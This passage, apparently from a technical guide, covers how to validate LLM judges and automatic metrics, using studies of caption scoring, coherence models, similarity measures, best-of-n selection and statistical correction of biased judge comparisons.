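They kept identical texts separate from blank inputs. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts but picked a winner on all 80 pairs of blank answers, so pooling the two would give a false preference rate of 67%, which describes neither case. The blank result covers only two prompts, one with empty answers and one with spaces, each repeated 40 times. This fault may not matter if a system rejects blank answers before they reach the judge.

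In their main study, two judges, each tested with two prompts, showed no preference between identical answers on 102 tasks. The upper bound on the error rate was 2.9%, below their limit of 5%. They also required a lower bound of at least 75% on the rate of choosing the better of two different answers. Both judges met this requirement under a neutral prompt but not under a strict one, where the lower bounds were 53.9% for Qwen2.5-32B (the earlier example of why neither control is enough alone) and 74.5% for the other judge.

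A later run on the same tasks produced the opposite failure. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b passed the test on pairs of different answers but failed the test on pairs of identical answers. It preferred one of the two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases (2%), and the upper bound on that rate was 6.0%, so the test couldn't establish that the rate was below 5%.

Usami and colleagues also tested the judges on pairs of programs that are written differently but behave identically on every permitted input. Recognizing that such programs are equivalent is harder than recognizing identical text. Three judges called a tie on all 96 pairs under both prompts and still passed the test of choosing a correct program over a faulty one.

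Another rule stopped the evaluation if more than 1% of outputs were invalid. One judge returned 211 of 612 verdicts in the wrong format, and the researchers drew no conclusions about its judgment. The three limits are working choices, not derived from how much harm errors would do, so missing one by half a percentage point is weak evidence that a judge is useless.

When the source document is blank, a judge that scores one summary at a time should give a low faithfulness score to any summary that makes factual claims. It should give a high score when a document is used as its own summary. If scores with blank documents stay high, or a comparison judge often prefers one of two identical texts, the validation should stop. The correct score for an empty summary is less clear because it contains no false claims, so the instructions need to specify how to score it.

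### Compare the judge with a lookup

A simple program with complete data can sometimes do the judge's whole task. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an outdated document. They used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both versions, and in some runs a line from a registry of replacements.

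With a correct registry, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A plain lookup in the registry catches all 48, so this result can't show that a judge adds anything. The researchers then removed half of the entries, which made those 24 outdated standards appear to be in force, so that a lookup catches none of them.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete registry | Caught with a warning that it was incomplete |
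|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the registry than without it, usually passing the answer without comment. The same happened with a different random set of removed entries, and when the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true.

Relying on an official registry is reasonable, and it helped in other cases. The test included older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of 48 outdated, but with the registry it made none of these errors. The warning led the judge to catch the cases it had missed, but it also brought back all 8 errors. It seems to have made the judge rely on the texts again rather than weigh both sources.

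Shah and colleagues also checked whether the judges' verdicts depended on dates and what reasons the judges gave. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B objected to 42 of 48 outdated citations. When the question concerned a date before the cited document had been replaced, the same 48 citations were correct, but Qwen still objected to 43 of them. It was apparently objecting to old documents without comparing dates. In the main study, Gemini complained about 22 of 48 answers that cited the new standard, but never said that the standard was out of date. Counting every complaint as a finding would have treated these complaints as objections to an outdated standard.

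If a judge catches only the cases a lookup would catch, the validation should pause until a test includes cases the lookup can't solve. This study had only 36 distinct removed entries across the two draws, all from one collection, so it is better evidence for the method than for a ranking of judges.

### When the cue belongs to the construct

A cue that a simple program can detect may be a legitimate part of what the judge is meant to measure. For example, a summary that names the wrong person is unfaithful, so a judge that compares names is doing part of its job. Shah and colleagues found that judges mistook updates for replacements only when the two titles were nearly identical. They hesitate to call this a shortcut because a replacement standard often does repeat the old title and much of the abstract. Title similarity would work poorly as a cue for contracts, where an amendment may look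 nothing like the original.

If a baseline matches the judge, the test is too weak to tell them apart, but the judge may still use a different method. Researchers had a similar debate about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text. Classifiers given only the statement did better than chance, which suggested that models given both might not be using the text.

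*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) took examples that a partial-input classifier got right and edited the text so that the correct answer changed. Models given both texts often changed their answers accordingly. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) studied more tasks and found that models given full inputs may still rely on only part of them, depending on the task and data.

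When a baseline matches a judge, the next step is to build items for which the cue and the construct would lead to different scores. For example, one could write a summary that reuses most of a document's words but reverses its main claim, and a faithful paraphrase that uses few of the document's words. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) inserted search terms into passages that didn't answer the search, which should not raise their relevance scores. It also rewrote passages at different lengths. Shorter versions received lower scores across models, while longer versions of passages with low relevance tended to receive higher scores.

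Style can be reversed too. In TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, true answers tend to contain negation or hedging, while false ones tend to be plain positive statements. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) built pairs with these styles swapped and used a language model to confirm that the true answers were still true and the false ones still false. People should check at least some of these edits, because the model might rely on the same cue that is being tested.

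Judges can do badly on items like these. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark where the answer that looks better is worse, and found that they agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after correcting for answer order. A small classifier trained on the same judges' internal activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the influence of features such as length was removed. The models therefore held useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect. But users of such a judge normally see only the verdict, so the validation should still count these cases as errors.

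## Testing whether the judge sees smaller differences in quality

Suppose a judge gives 9 to every matched pair and 2 to every mismatched pair. Its AUC and Cliff's delta are both 1, but it can't rank two real summaries, because both get a 9.

In the running example, the human readers preferred one aligned summary to another in 12 of the 15 comparisons and scored the other three as ties. The two-value judge ties all 12, so if a coin flip broke each tie, it would agree with the readers about half the time. The running example's own judge orders four of the 12 as the readers do, ties one and reverses seven. Neither judge would be useful for choosing between these summaries, although the two-value judge has an AUC of 1 and the example's own judge has an AUC of 0.958.

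The test with random mismatches therefore only sets a floor. A judge that passes it may still miss every difference that matters in practice.

### Choosing between two correct captions

Research on image captions shows how large this gap can be. Pascal-50S, a data set from 2015, has 4,000 pairs of captions, split evenly over four categories, with 48 human judgments on each pair. People wrote both captions in two of the categories. In one of these, both captions are correct, and in the other, one caption was written for a different image. A metric gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the caption that most raters preferred, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

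In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used this data set to test a metric of the same name. The metric is based on CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers. The score is 2.5 times the cosine similarity of the image's list and the text's list, with negative values set to zero. The table shows accuracy in percent for CLIPScore, some other metrics and a baseline that uses only length.

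| Metric | One caption from another image | Two correct human captions | Two correct machine captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 52.3 | 51.7 | 49.6 |
| CIDEr | 98.1 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| TIGEr | 99.8 | 56.0 | 74.2 |
| ViLBERTScore | 99.6 | 49.9 | 75.8 |
| CLIPScore | 99.3 | 56.5 | 70.4 |
| CLIPScore with reference captions | 99.6 | 64.5 | 72.8 |

With 1,000 pairs per category, the margin of error is about 3 points. When both captions were correct and written by humans, ViLBERTScore did no better than guessing, and CLIPScore did only slightly better. CLIPScore's near-perfect result in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because CLIP was trained to give matching images and captions high similarity and mismatched ones low similarity.

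A test of intermediate difficulty compared correct captions with copies in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore rated the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time, which was also an intermediate result.

The low figures for two correct captions are partly due to how the captions were rated. The raters compared the two candidates with another person's caption of the image, without seeing the image itself. *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (2024) points out that the caption closer to a randomly chosen reference isn't necessarily the better one. This rating method probably favors metrics that use reference captions, which may explain part of CLIPScore's gain in the last row.

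Later metrics narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Polos* (2024), which learns from human feedback, reached 70.0% on pairs of correct human captions and 79.0% on pairs of machine captions. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reported 68.8% and 77.4%. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) called these two categories the most challenging and found that additional training helped most there.

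Averaging accuracy across categories can hide poor performance on the harder ones. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports one accuracy per metric, averaged over the four categories. CLIPScore gets a respectable 80.7% because the two easy categories raise its average.

### Shuffled documents and real incoherence

Researchers who study coherence, or how well a text's sentences fit together, faced the same problem. According to *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), the most common test in that field is whether a model can tell a document from a copy with its sentences shuffled. The shuffled copy is a negative control, like a mismatched summary.

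Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, trained five models to make this distinction on *Wall Street Journal* articles. They then gave each model 20,680 pairs, each with a human and a machine translation of a news text, and checked how often it preferred the human one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original or shuffled | Human or machine translation | The same, after retraining on translations |
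|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6 | 51.8 | 48.7 |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Lexicalized neural entity grid | 88.5 | 49.3 | 56.8 |
| Transferable model | 91.8 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Unified model | 93.2 | 43.4 | 77.4 |

The best model on shuffled documents was the worst on translations, and the order of the five models was almost reversed between the two tasks. Five models are too few to conclude that a better score on one task generally means a worse score on the other, but the shuffle test clearly failed to predict which model would be useful. Label errors probably don't explain this result, because three people ranked 100 sets of translations and consistently found the human translation more coherent (agreement 0.84).

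Mohiuddin and colleagues suggest that this happens because translation systems mostly work sentence by sentence, so two translations of a text have their sentences in the same order. A model that has learned to detect wrong order therefore has no difference in order to detect. Even on shuffled text, accuracy fell to between 57% and 77% when the shuffling affected only one to three short stretches of each article.

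Retraining on translations raised the unified model's accuracy by 34 points, but some or all of that gain may come from learning to recognize machine translation rather than to judge coherence. The model's agreement with people on how to rank the machine translations rose only from 0.78 to 0.83.

In the insertion test, an alternative to shuffling, a model has to find where a missing sentence belongs. Models often get only 10% to 20% right, though some sentences may fit in several places. *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) trains one model on five tasks, including sentence reordering, that together cover cohesion, consistency and relevance.

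### Texts with opposite meanings

A summary that reverses the document's main claim is a much harder negative control than a summary of another document, because it shares a topic and nearly all its words with the correct summary. In *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025) tested 18 similarity measures on changes of this kind, using short descriptions of programming tasks. Each score below is an average on a scale from 0 to 1.

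| Measure | Synonyms substituted | Negation added or removed | Antonyms substituted | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The first measure compares texts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to them. It would do very well on random mismatches, since its similarity score is 0.83 for a version with synonyms and 0.03 for unrelated text. But it scores a text as more similar to its negation than to a version with synonyms. That may be acceptable in a search engine, where someone looking for "enable security" might also want pages about disabling it, but it would be a serious flaw in a judge of faithfulness, which would score a contradiction above an accurate paraphrase.

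GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, handled opposites in text much better, but had more trouble with code. It gave an average score of 0.00 to pairs of programs that solve different problems, and 0.62 to pairs in which one program had a changed operator, such as a minus instead of a plus. Pairs of correct programs that solved the same problem with different complexity averaged 0.63, so GPT-4o rated a broken near-copy about as highly, on average, as a correct alternative. Nikiema and colleagues call its moderate scores for broken code appropriate uncertainty, which seems generous because test runs had confirmed that the changed programs behaved differently.

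They also report that measuring the distance between embeddings differently greatly improves CodeBERT, an embedding model for code, but the change lowered the scores without correcting their order. The average for broken programs fell from 0.999 to 0.758, and the average for programs whose behavior hadn't changed fell from 0.998 to 0.688, so the broken programs still scored higher.

### Versions of known, decreasing quality

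Graded degradation tests a judge on several versions of the same artifact, each worse than the one before. If the judge detects quality, its scores should fall at every step. Suppose someone adds false statements to a faithful summary, and two judges give these invented scores:

| False statements added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Judge B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

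Both judges separate the best version from the worst, but only judge A ranks all four in the right order. Judge B detects no difference until a version has more than two errors. This kind of test can show roughly how large a difference must be for a judge to detect it.

Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts*, built such a test at IBM, called REFINE. For each input with *k* versions, they count the pairs of versions in which the better one gets the higher score:

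alignment = correctly ordered pairs / (*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

REFINE then averages this over all inputs. Judge A gets 6/6, or 1, and judge B gets 3/6, or 0.5. A tie counts as a failure here, whereas AUC would give it half credit. The two-value judge from the start of this section would give every version a 9, since they all belong to the right document, so its alignment would be 0. With three versions, as in REFINE's experiments, no judge that uses only two scores can exceed 2/3.

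REFINE lowers quality in three ways. For translating COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java, the researchers used models with 70 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, expecting smaller models to translate worse. For code written from instructions, they had a model insert errors, then more errors. For summaries of COBOL programs, they copied the start of a good summary and let a second model continue it while favoring less likely words. They copied 70% and 40% of the original for a coarse series, and 80% and 60% for a finer one.

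The procedure starts with large differences, drops the weak judges, and tests the rest on smaller ones. On the coarse summaries, it eliminated four of 12 combinations of model and prompt, but the other eight were too close to separate. The top three did worse on the finer series, as intended, and two improved after the team rewrote their prompts. Fandina and colleagues report that REFINE identified configurations that raised alignment from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some tasks. This gain is substantial, since a judge that uses only two scores can reach 0.67.

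However, no person confirmed the order of quality. Language models scored all the versions, and the researchers discarded any set whose scores didn't follow the expected order. For the coarse summaries, this left 147 of 285 sets. The two models used for this filtering, Llama 3 405B and Mistral Medium, were also candidates, and both finished in the top three. The test may have favored them by keeping only sets whose order they could already detect. The researchers also rewrote the prompts after studying failures on the finer series, then tested them on the same series, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new programs.

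The versions can also differ in ways that weren't intended. In the published example, the medium-quality summary starts to discuss COBOL in general, in broken English. A judge could rank it below the original for its grammar, without checking whether it describes the program correctly. As with the edited pairs discussed earlier, any drop in score needs to be compared with the effect of a harmless edit.

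### Measuring both kinds of edit

Ryan and colleagues make that comparison for AutoMetrics, their system for building judges from small amounts of human feedback. They use two measures, computed on normalized scores:

Sensitivity = the share of items whose degraded version scores lower than the original

Stability = 1 − the average absolute change in score after a harmless edit

The harmless edits include rephrasing, reordering and replacing words with synonyms. Sensitivity was between 81.0% and 97.8% on three data sets covering simplified sentences, chatbot answers and travel plans. Stability was better than a random baseline on all three.

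Agreement with people on the same three tasks was much lower. Ryan and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the better of two underlying models, tau was 0.32 to 0.37, so the metrics and the human ratings agreed on the order of only about two pairs in three. Detecting deliberate damage is evidently easier than ranking ordinary outputs, though noise in the human ratings also lowers tau.

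A judge can score well on both measures without being able to tell harmful edits from harmless ones, because sensitivity counts how often the score falls and stability measures how far it moves. Suppose every edit, harmful or harmless, lowers a judge's score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is then 100% and stability is 0.98. Reporting how often harmless edits lower the score would reveal the problem.

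Chen and colleagues avoid the loophole by counting changed verdicts in both cases. Their invariance, *S*, is the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter. Their sensitivity, *R*, is the probability that it changes after an edit that should change it. They prove that neither value limits the other. Because no edit belongs to both groups, one can define a judge with any combination of *S* and *R* between 0 and 1.

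The proof shows that evidence of high invariance, however extensive, can't establish sensitivity. It doesn't show that *S* and *R* are unrelated in real judges, because the imaginary judge has to detect which kind of edit it received. The proof also gives a reason not to average the two. A judge that never changes its verdict (*S* = 1, *R* = 0) and one that always changes it (*S* = 0, *R* = 1) both average 0.5.

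In Chen and colleagues' experiment on overstated scientific claims, some edits widened the scope of a claim, for example from "some" cases to "all", and others made it stronger, for example by deleting "may". To avoid testing models against other models' opinions, the researchers had three people label all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. The annotators agreed on 85% of comparisons. An edit counted as meaningful only if most of them thought it changed the claim in the intended direction, and 246 of 288 edits met this standard.

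They asked each judge for a grade, then chose a cut-off at which at least 90% of harmless edits did not change the verdict. Otherwise, a judge could look more sensitive just because its cut-off was easily triggered. At these cut-offs, the seven judges averaged 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity, as noted earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093.

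| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to a neighboring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Conditions removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Yes | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Yes | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | No | 8.4% |
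| Tone changed | No | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | No | 2.9% |

All seven judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength, by 12 percentage points on average (95% interval 5 to 19). Such a judge would be a poor choice for checking whether summaries of medical research keep the original hedges.

The 0.945 is probably too high as a general estimate of invariance, because Chen and colleagues had to drop two kinds of edit that changed length. Both were intended to be harmless, but the annotators couldn't agree that they were. Early versions added filler such as "as is well known", which is itself a claim, and one annotator thought that more precise naming also changed a sentence's claim. The 0.319 may be too low, since a judge can detect a change that is too small to alter its verdict. Most of the seven models were also small or inexpensive, so stronger ones might do better.

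Public test sets may not reveal this weakness, because surface form alone reproduces 55% to 67% of their labels. That range covers four of the five sets that Chen and colleagues examined; the fifth, HelpSteer2, has no paired comparisons. The figure was lowest for RM-Bench (54.7%), whose answers vary in style by design, and highest for the human votes in MT-Bench (67.4%). RewardBench was designed so that the better answer wouldn't be the longer one, and as a result, picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

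One proposal is to report how much more often people agree with a set's labels than the best predictor that uses only surface features. If people agreed with 80% of the labels and the predictor with 67%, only 13 percentage points would be left for showing that a judge uses more than surface features.

### Comparing systems of similar ability

Judges often compare whole systems rather than single artifacts, for example to decide whether a new training method has improved a chatbot. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, checked how well eight automated evaluators do this when the systems are close. They compared each evaluator's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. They computed Kendall's tau over all pairs of systems, then only over pairs that the evaluator scored within a given margin. These are four of the eight:

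| Evaluator | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.196 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.076 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.207 |

Ignoring ties, the evaluator and the human voters order about 93% of pairs the same way at a tau of 0.869, but only about 60% at 0.196. Xu and colleagues estimate that recent papers using these four evaluators typically report improvements of about 2 points, so the high overall correlation is weak evidence that those improvements are real.

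Some of the drop would occur even with a good evaluator. When two systems are nearly equal, small random errors in either the evaluator's ranking or the human ranking can reverse their order. There are also few pairs to compare at the narrowest margins. Checking the evaluators against a second, independent sample of human votes on the same pairs would show how much of the drop is due to noise in the votes.

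The choice of reference model can also hide small differences between systems. AlpacaEval scores a system by how often its answers beat those of one fixed reference model. If the reference always wins, a weak system and a slightly better one both score 0. WildBench averages the results against three references of different strengths. For systems less than 2 points apart, its tau was 0.455, compared with −0.43 to 0 when each reference was used alone. But using three references costs three times as much, and when Xu and colleagues mixed references in AlpacaEval without raising the budget, they found no consistent improvement.

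Xu and colleagues recommend validating evaluators on realistic pairs of systems. A team comparing successive versions of one summarizer would therefore need human ratings for versions about as close in quality as those it will choose between. Adding a much weaker system to the set would raise the judge's correlation with human ratings without making the judge any better at comparing similar versions.

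## Deciding what the score may be used for

A strong validation result for one use of a judge's scores can be nearly irrelevant to another. The table covers four common uses.

| Use | Results that bear on it | Results that are weak evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening out wrong pairings | Error rates at the chosen cut-off, on mismatches like those that really occur | Correlation with human ratings of correctly paired items |
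| Choosing the best of several answers | How much better the chosen answers are than random ones | AUC against mismatched pairs, correlation over all prompts |
| Comparing two systems or conditions | The judge's errors in each condition, checked on the same items | Overall accuracy |
| Training or optimizing against the score | Independent ratings of the outputs that the optimization produces | Accuracy on outputs from before the optimization |

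### Screening out wrong pairings

The test with matched and mismatched pairs is direct evidence for using the score in screening, because the task is the same. But the mismatches should resemble real mistakes. If clerks usually misfile a summary under another case on the same subject, an AUC measured with randomly mismatched documents will be too high.

The cut-off matters more than the AUC when wrong pairings are rare. In the earlier archive, where 1 summary in 100 was misfiled, fewer than 6% of the judge's warnings were correct. For half the warnings to be correct, a judge that caught every misfiled summary could wrongly flag only about 1% of the correctly filed ones. By the earlier rule for unbroken records, confirming a false-flag rate that low at 95% confidence requires at least 299 correctly filed summaries with no false flags.

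A judge that gives 9 to every matched pair and 2 to every mismatched pair would be ideal here. It doesn't need to agree with people about which correctly filed summaries are better.

### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and a reference score stored with the data served as the standard. The main measure was

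recovery = (quality of chosen answers − quality of random answers) / (quality of best answers − quality of random answers)

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the reference over all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers to the same prompt with tied scores | 67% |
| Prompts where the judge chose the best answer | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Guessing would pick the best answer about 25% of the time. The overall correlation looks better than that because 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores came from differences between prompts. On some prompts, the judge and the reference both gave every model's answer a low score, and that agreement doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt.

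Ties made this worse, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is 0.74.

Landesberg also added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. This raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. Summaries of the wrong document can inflate a judge's results in the same way.

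In one test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge which of two answers was better, instead of scoring each separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that did not show in its separate scores. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included the unhelpful answer and choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. When Landesberg compared every answer with every other in sets of four, direct comparison did worse than separate scores, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. A team should therefore test the method with the number of candidates it will use in practice.

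In these data, a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover half of the possible gain from choosing among four answers. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 reached a correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the gain, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.23 and recovered 18.6%. Rescaling the judges' scores to fit the reference raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because it didn't change how the judges ranked the answers.

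Most of the candidates in the main test came from different models or prompts. In practice, candidates often come from one model and differ less. A pilot with such candidates had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. It covered 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is imprecise. The main study also assumed its stored reference scores were correct, and errors in them would lower recovery.

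### Comparing two systems or conditions

A correlation over many prompts is more relevant to comparing whole systems, but it doesn't show that the comparison is fair. A judge with many errors can rank two systems correctly if it makes the same errors on both, while a fairly accurate judge can give different scores to equally good systems if its errors favor one of them.

Suppose a judge flags unfaithful summaries. Let *p* be the share of a system's summaries that really are unfaithful, α the share of faithful summaries that the judge wrongly flags, and β the share of unfaithful ones it misses. Then

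share flagged = (1 − β) × *p* + α × (1 − *p*)

In an invented example, 20% of the summaries from each of two systems, A and B, are unfaithful. The judge misses 10% of the unfaithful summaries from each system, but it wrongly flags 5% of A's faithful summaries and 15% of B's, perhaps because B's style is unusual.

A: 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%

B: 0.90 × 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 30%

B looks 8 points worse, although the systems are equally faithful and the judge is right about 90% of all the summaries. With 1,000 summaries per system, the p-value is about 0.00005, and a larger sample would only make the false difference more significant.

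If α and β are the same for both systems, subtracting one equation from the other gives

measured difference = (1 − α − β) × true difference

If the judge's error rates are the same on both sides of a comparison, its errors shrink a real difference but can't create one. With rates of 5% and 10%, for example, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8.5.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports a distortion of this kind in a study of how language models respond to pressure. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and then received different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims using fixed rules, with a language-model judge for unclear cases. On 288 responses, its F1 score (an average of the share of its flags that are right and the share of unsupported claims it catches) was 0.916,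 but its rate of false flags ranged from 2.6% for one kind of prompt to 33.3% for another.

Crayton then had another language model rate the responses to 300 matched combinations of model and question. According to the automatic scorer, a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral follow-up. With the new ratings, the difference was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 7.8. A second rater also got 2.3. Two other comparisons kept their direction. One fell from 11.3 points to 7.0, and the other went from −16.3 to −16.7.

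Both raters were language models, so they may share an error, and the 9.3 may have been closer to the truth. The false-flag rates come from only 20 to 38 responses per prompt, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.11). The matched re-rating is better evidence because it directly measures the change in the reported difference.

The same scorer had an F1 of only 0.669 on 550 responses that Crayton chose to include many difficult cases. Such a sample helps find failures, but the scorer's accuracy on it doesn't describe its accuracy across the full study. To support a comparison, a team should draw items at random, have people rate both systems' outputs on those items without knowing which system wrote them, and report the judge's errors for each system separately.

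### Correcting the judge with human labels

Once a team has some human ratings, it can use them to correct the judge's estimate. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between systems:

corrected difference = λ × *U* + (*H* − λ × *L*)

Here *H* is the difference between the systems in the human ratings, *L* is the difference in the judge's scores on the same documents, and *U* is the difference in the judge's scores on the documents without human ratings. The weight λ controls how much the judge's scores affect the estimate. If people rate a random sample of the documents, *U* and *L* are equal on average, so the judge's bias cancels, whatever its cause.

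Suppose systems A and B each summarize 1,000 documents, and people score both summaries for 100 of them. On those 100, the difference between A and B is 9 points in the judge's scores and 1 point in the human scores. On the other 900, the difference in the judge's scores is 8 points. With λ at 1, the corrected difference is 8 + (1 − 9) = 0 points.

The judge's scores alone would give a 95% interval of only ±4 points, but it would be centered on the wrong value. The correction widens the interval to about ±9 if the judge's errors on the two systems are independent, compared with ±11 from the human ratings alone. Using the best weight, about 0.6 here, narrows it to ±8. When unrated documents are plentiful, the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between its differences and the human ones, so a correlation of 0.63 reduces the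 number by about 40%.

The correction is still needed when a judge's agreement with people is high. In simulations of biased judges giving ratings from 1 to 5, Arawjo found that false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias looks significant when a judge has little random error.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies the correction, which can prevent false findings, as a test on real essays shows. Six language models scored 860 essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed with human raters' scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66. An uncorrected test of the models' scores found a difference between the topics (p = 0.0002). A test of the human scores for all the essays did not find one (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected test, which used human scores for only 30 essays per topic (p = 0.31). Over 300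 random choices of those 30, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time, which is the expected false positive rate.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per condition, all from items that weren't used to tune the judge. The squared correlation between judge and human scores should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. Even at 0.42 in the essay example, 30 human ratings combined with the judge's scores were only as informative as about 47 human ratings alone.

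### When the correction fails

Another correction uses the judge's error rates. Equal error rates shrink a difference by the factor 1 − α − β, so dividing by that factor restores it. This factor, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Error rates measured on one system's outputs may not hold for another's, and correcting both systems' scores with them can enlarge a false difference. In the invented example, A's error rates give a *J* of 0.85. Applying them to both systems divides the false difference of 8 points by 0.85, which increases it to 9.4. With a *J* of 0.1, the correction would multiply any false difference by ten.

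Fiedler (2026) shows this happening in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
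| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates gives the wrong answer, with high confidence, about which model is better. Prediction-powered inference gets the direction of the difference right, but its interval still misses the true value. Its error is less severe because it gives a poor judge little weight and relies mostly on the human labels.

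Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values. On biology questions, the difference was clearly not zero, which would have warned a careful user. But a good result on this check does not guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction turned a near-tie (+0.3 points) into a significant gap of −8.9 points.

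Small samples are a more ordinary problem. Crayton tried a correction with separate error rates for each prompt, based on 48 responses per prompt, and got a difference of 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. A team with a result like that should report that it can't tell which condition is worse.

### Training or optimizing against the score

All of this assumes that the outputs don't change in response to the judge. When a team trains a model to score well, or picks the best of very many outputs, it is searching for outputs that the judge scores highly, including any whose high scores are mistakes. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

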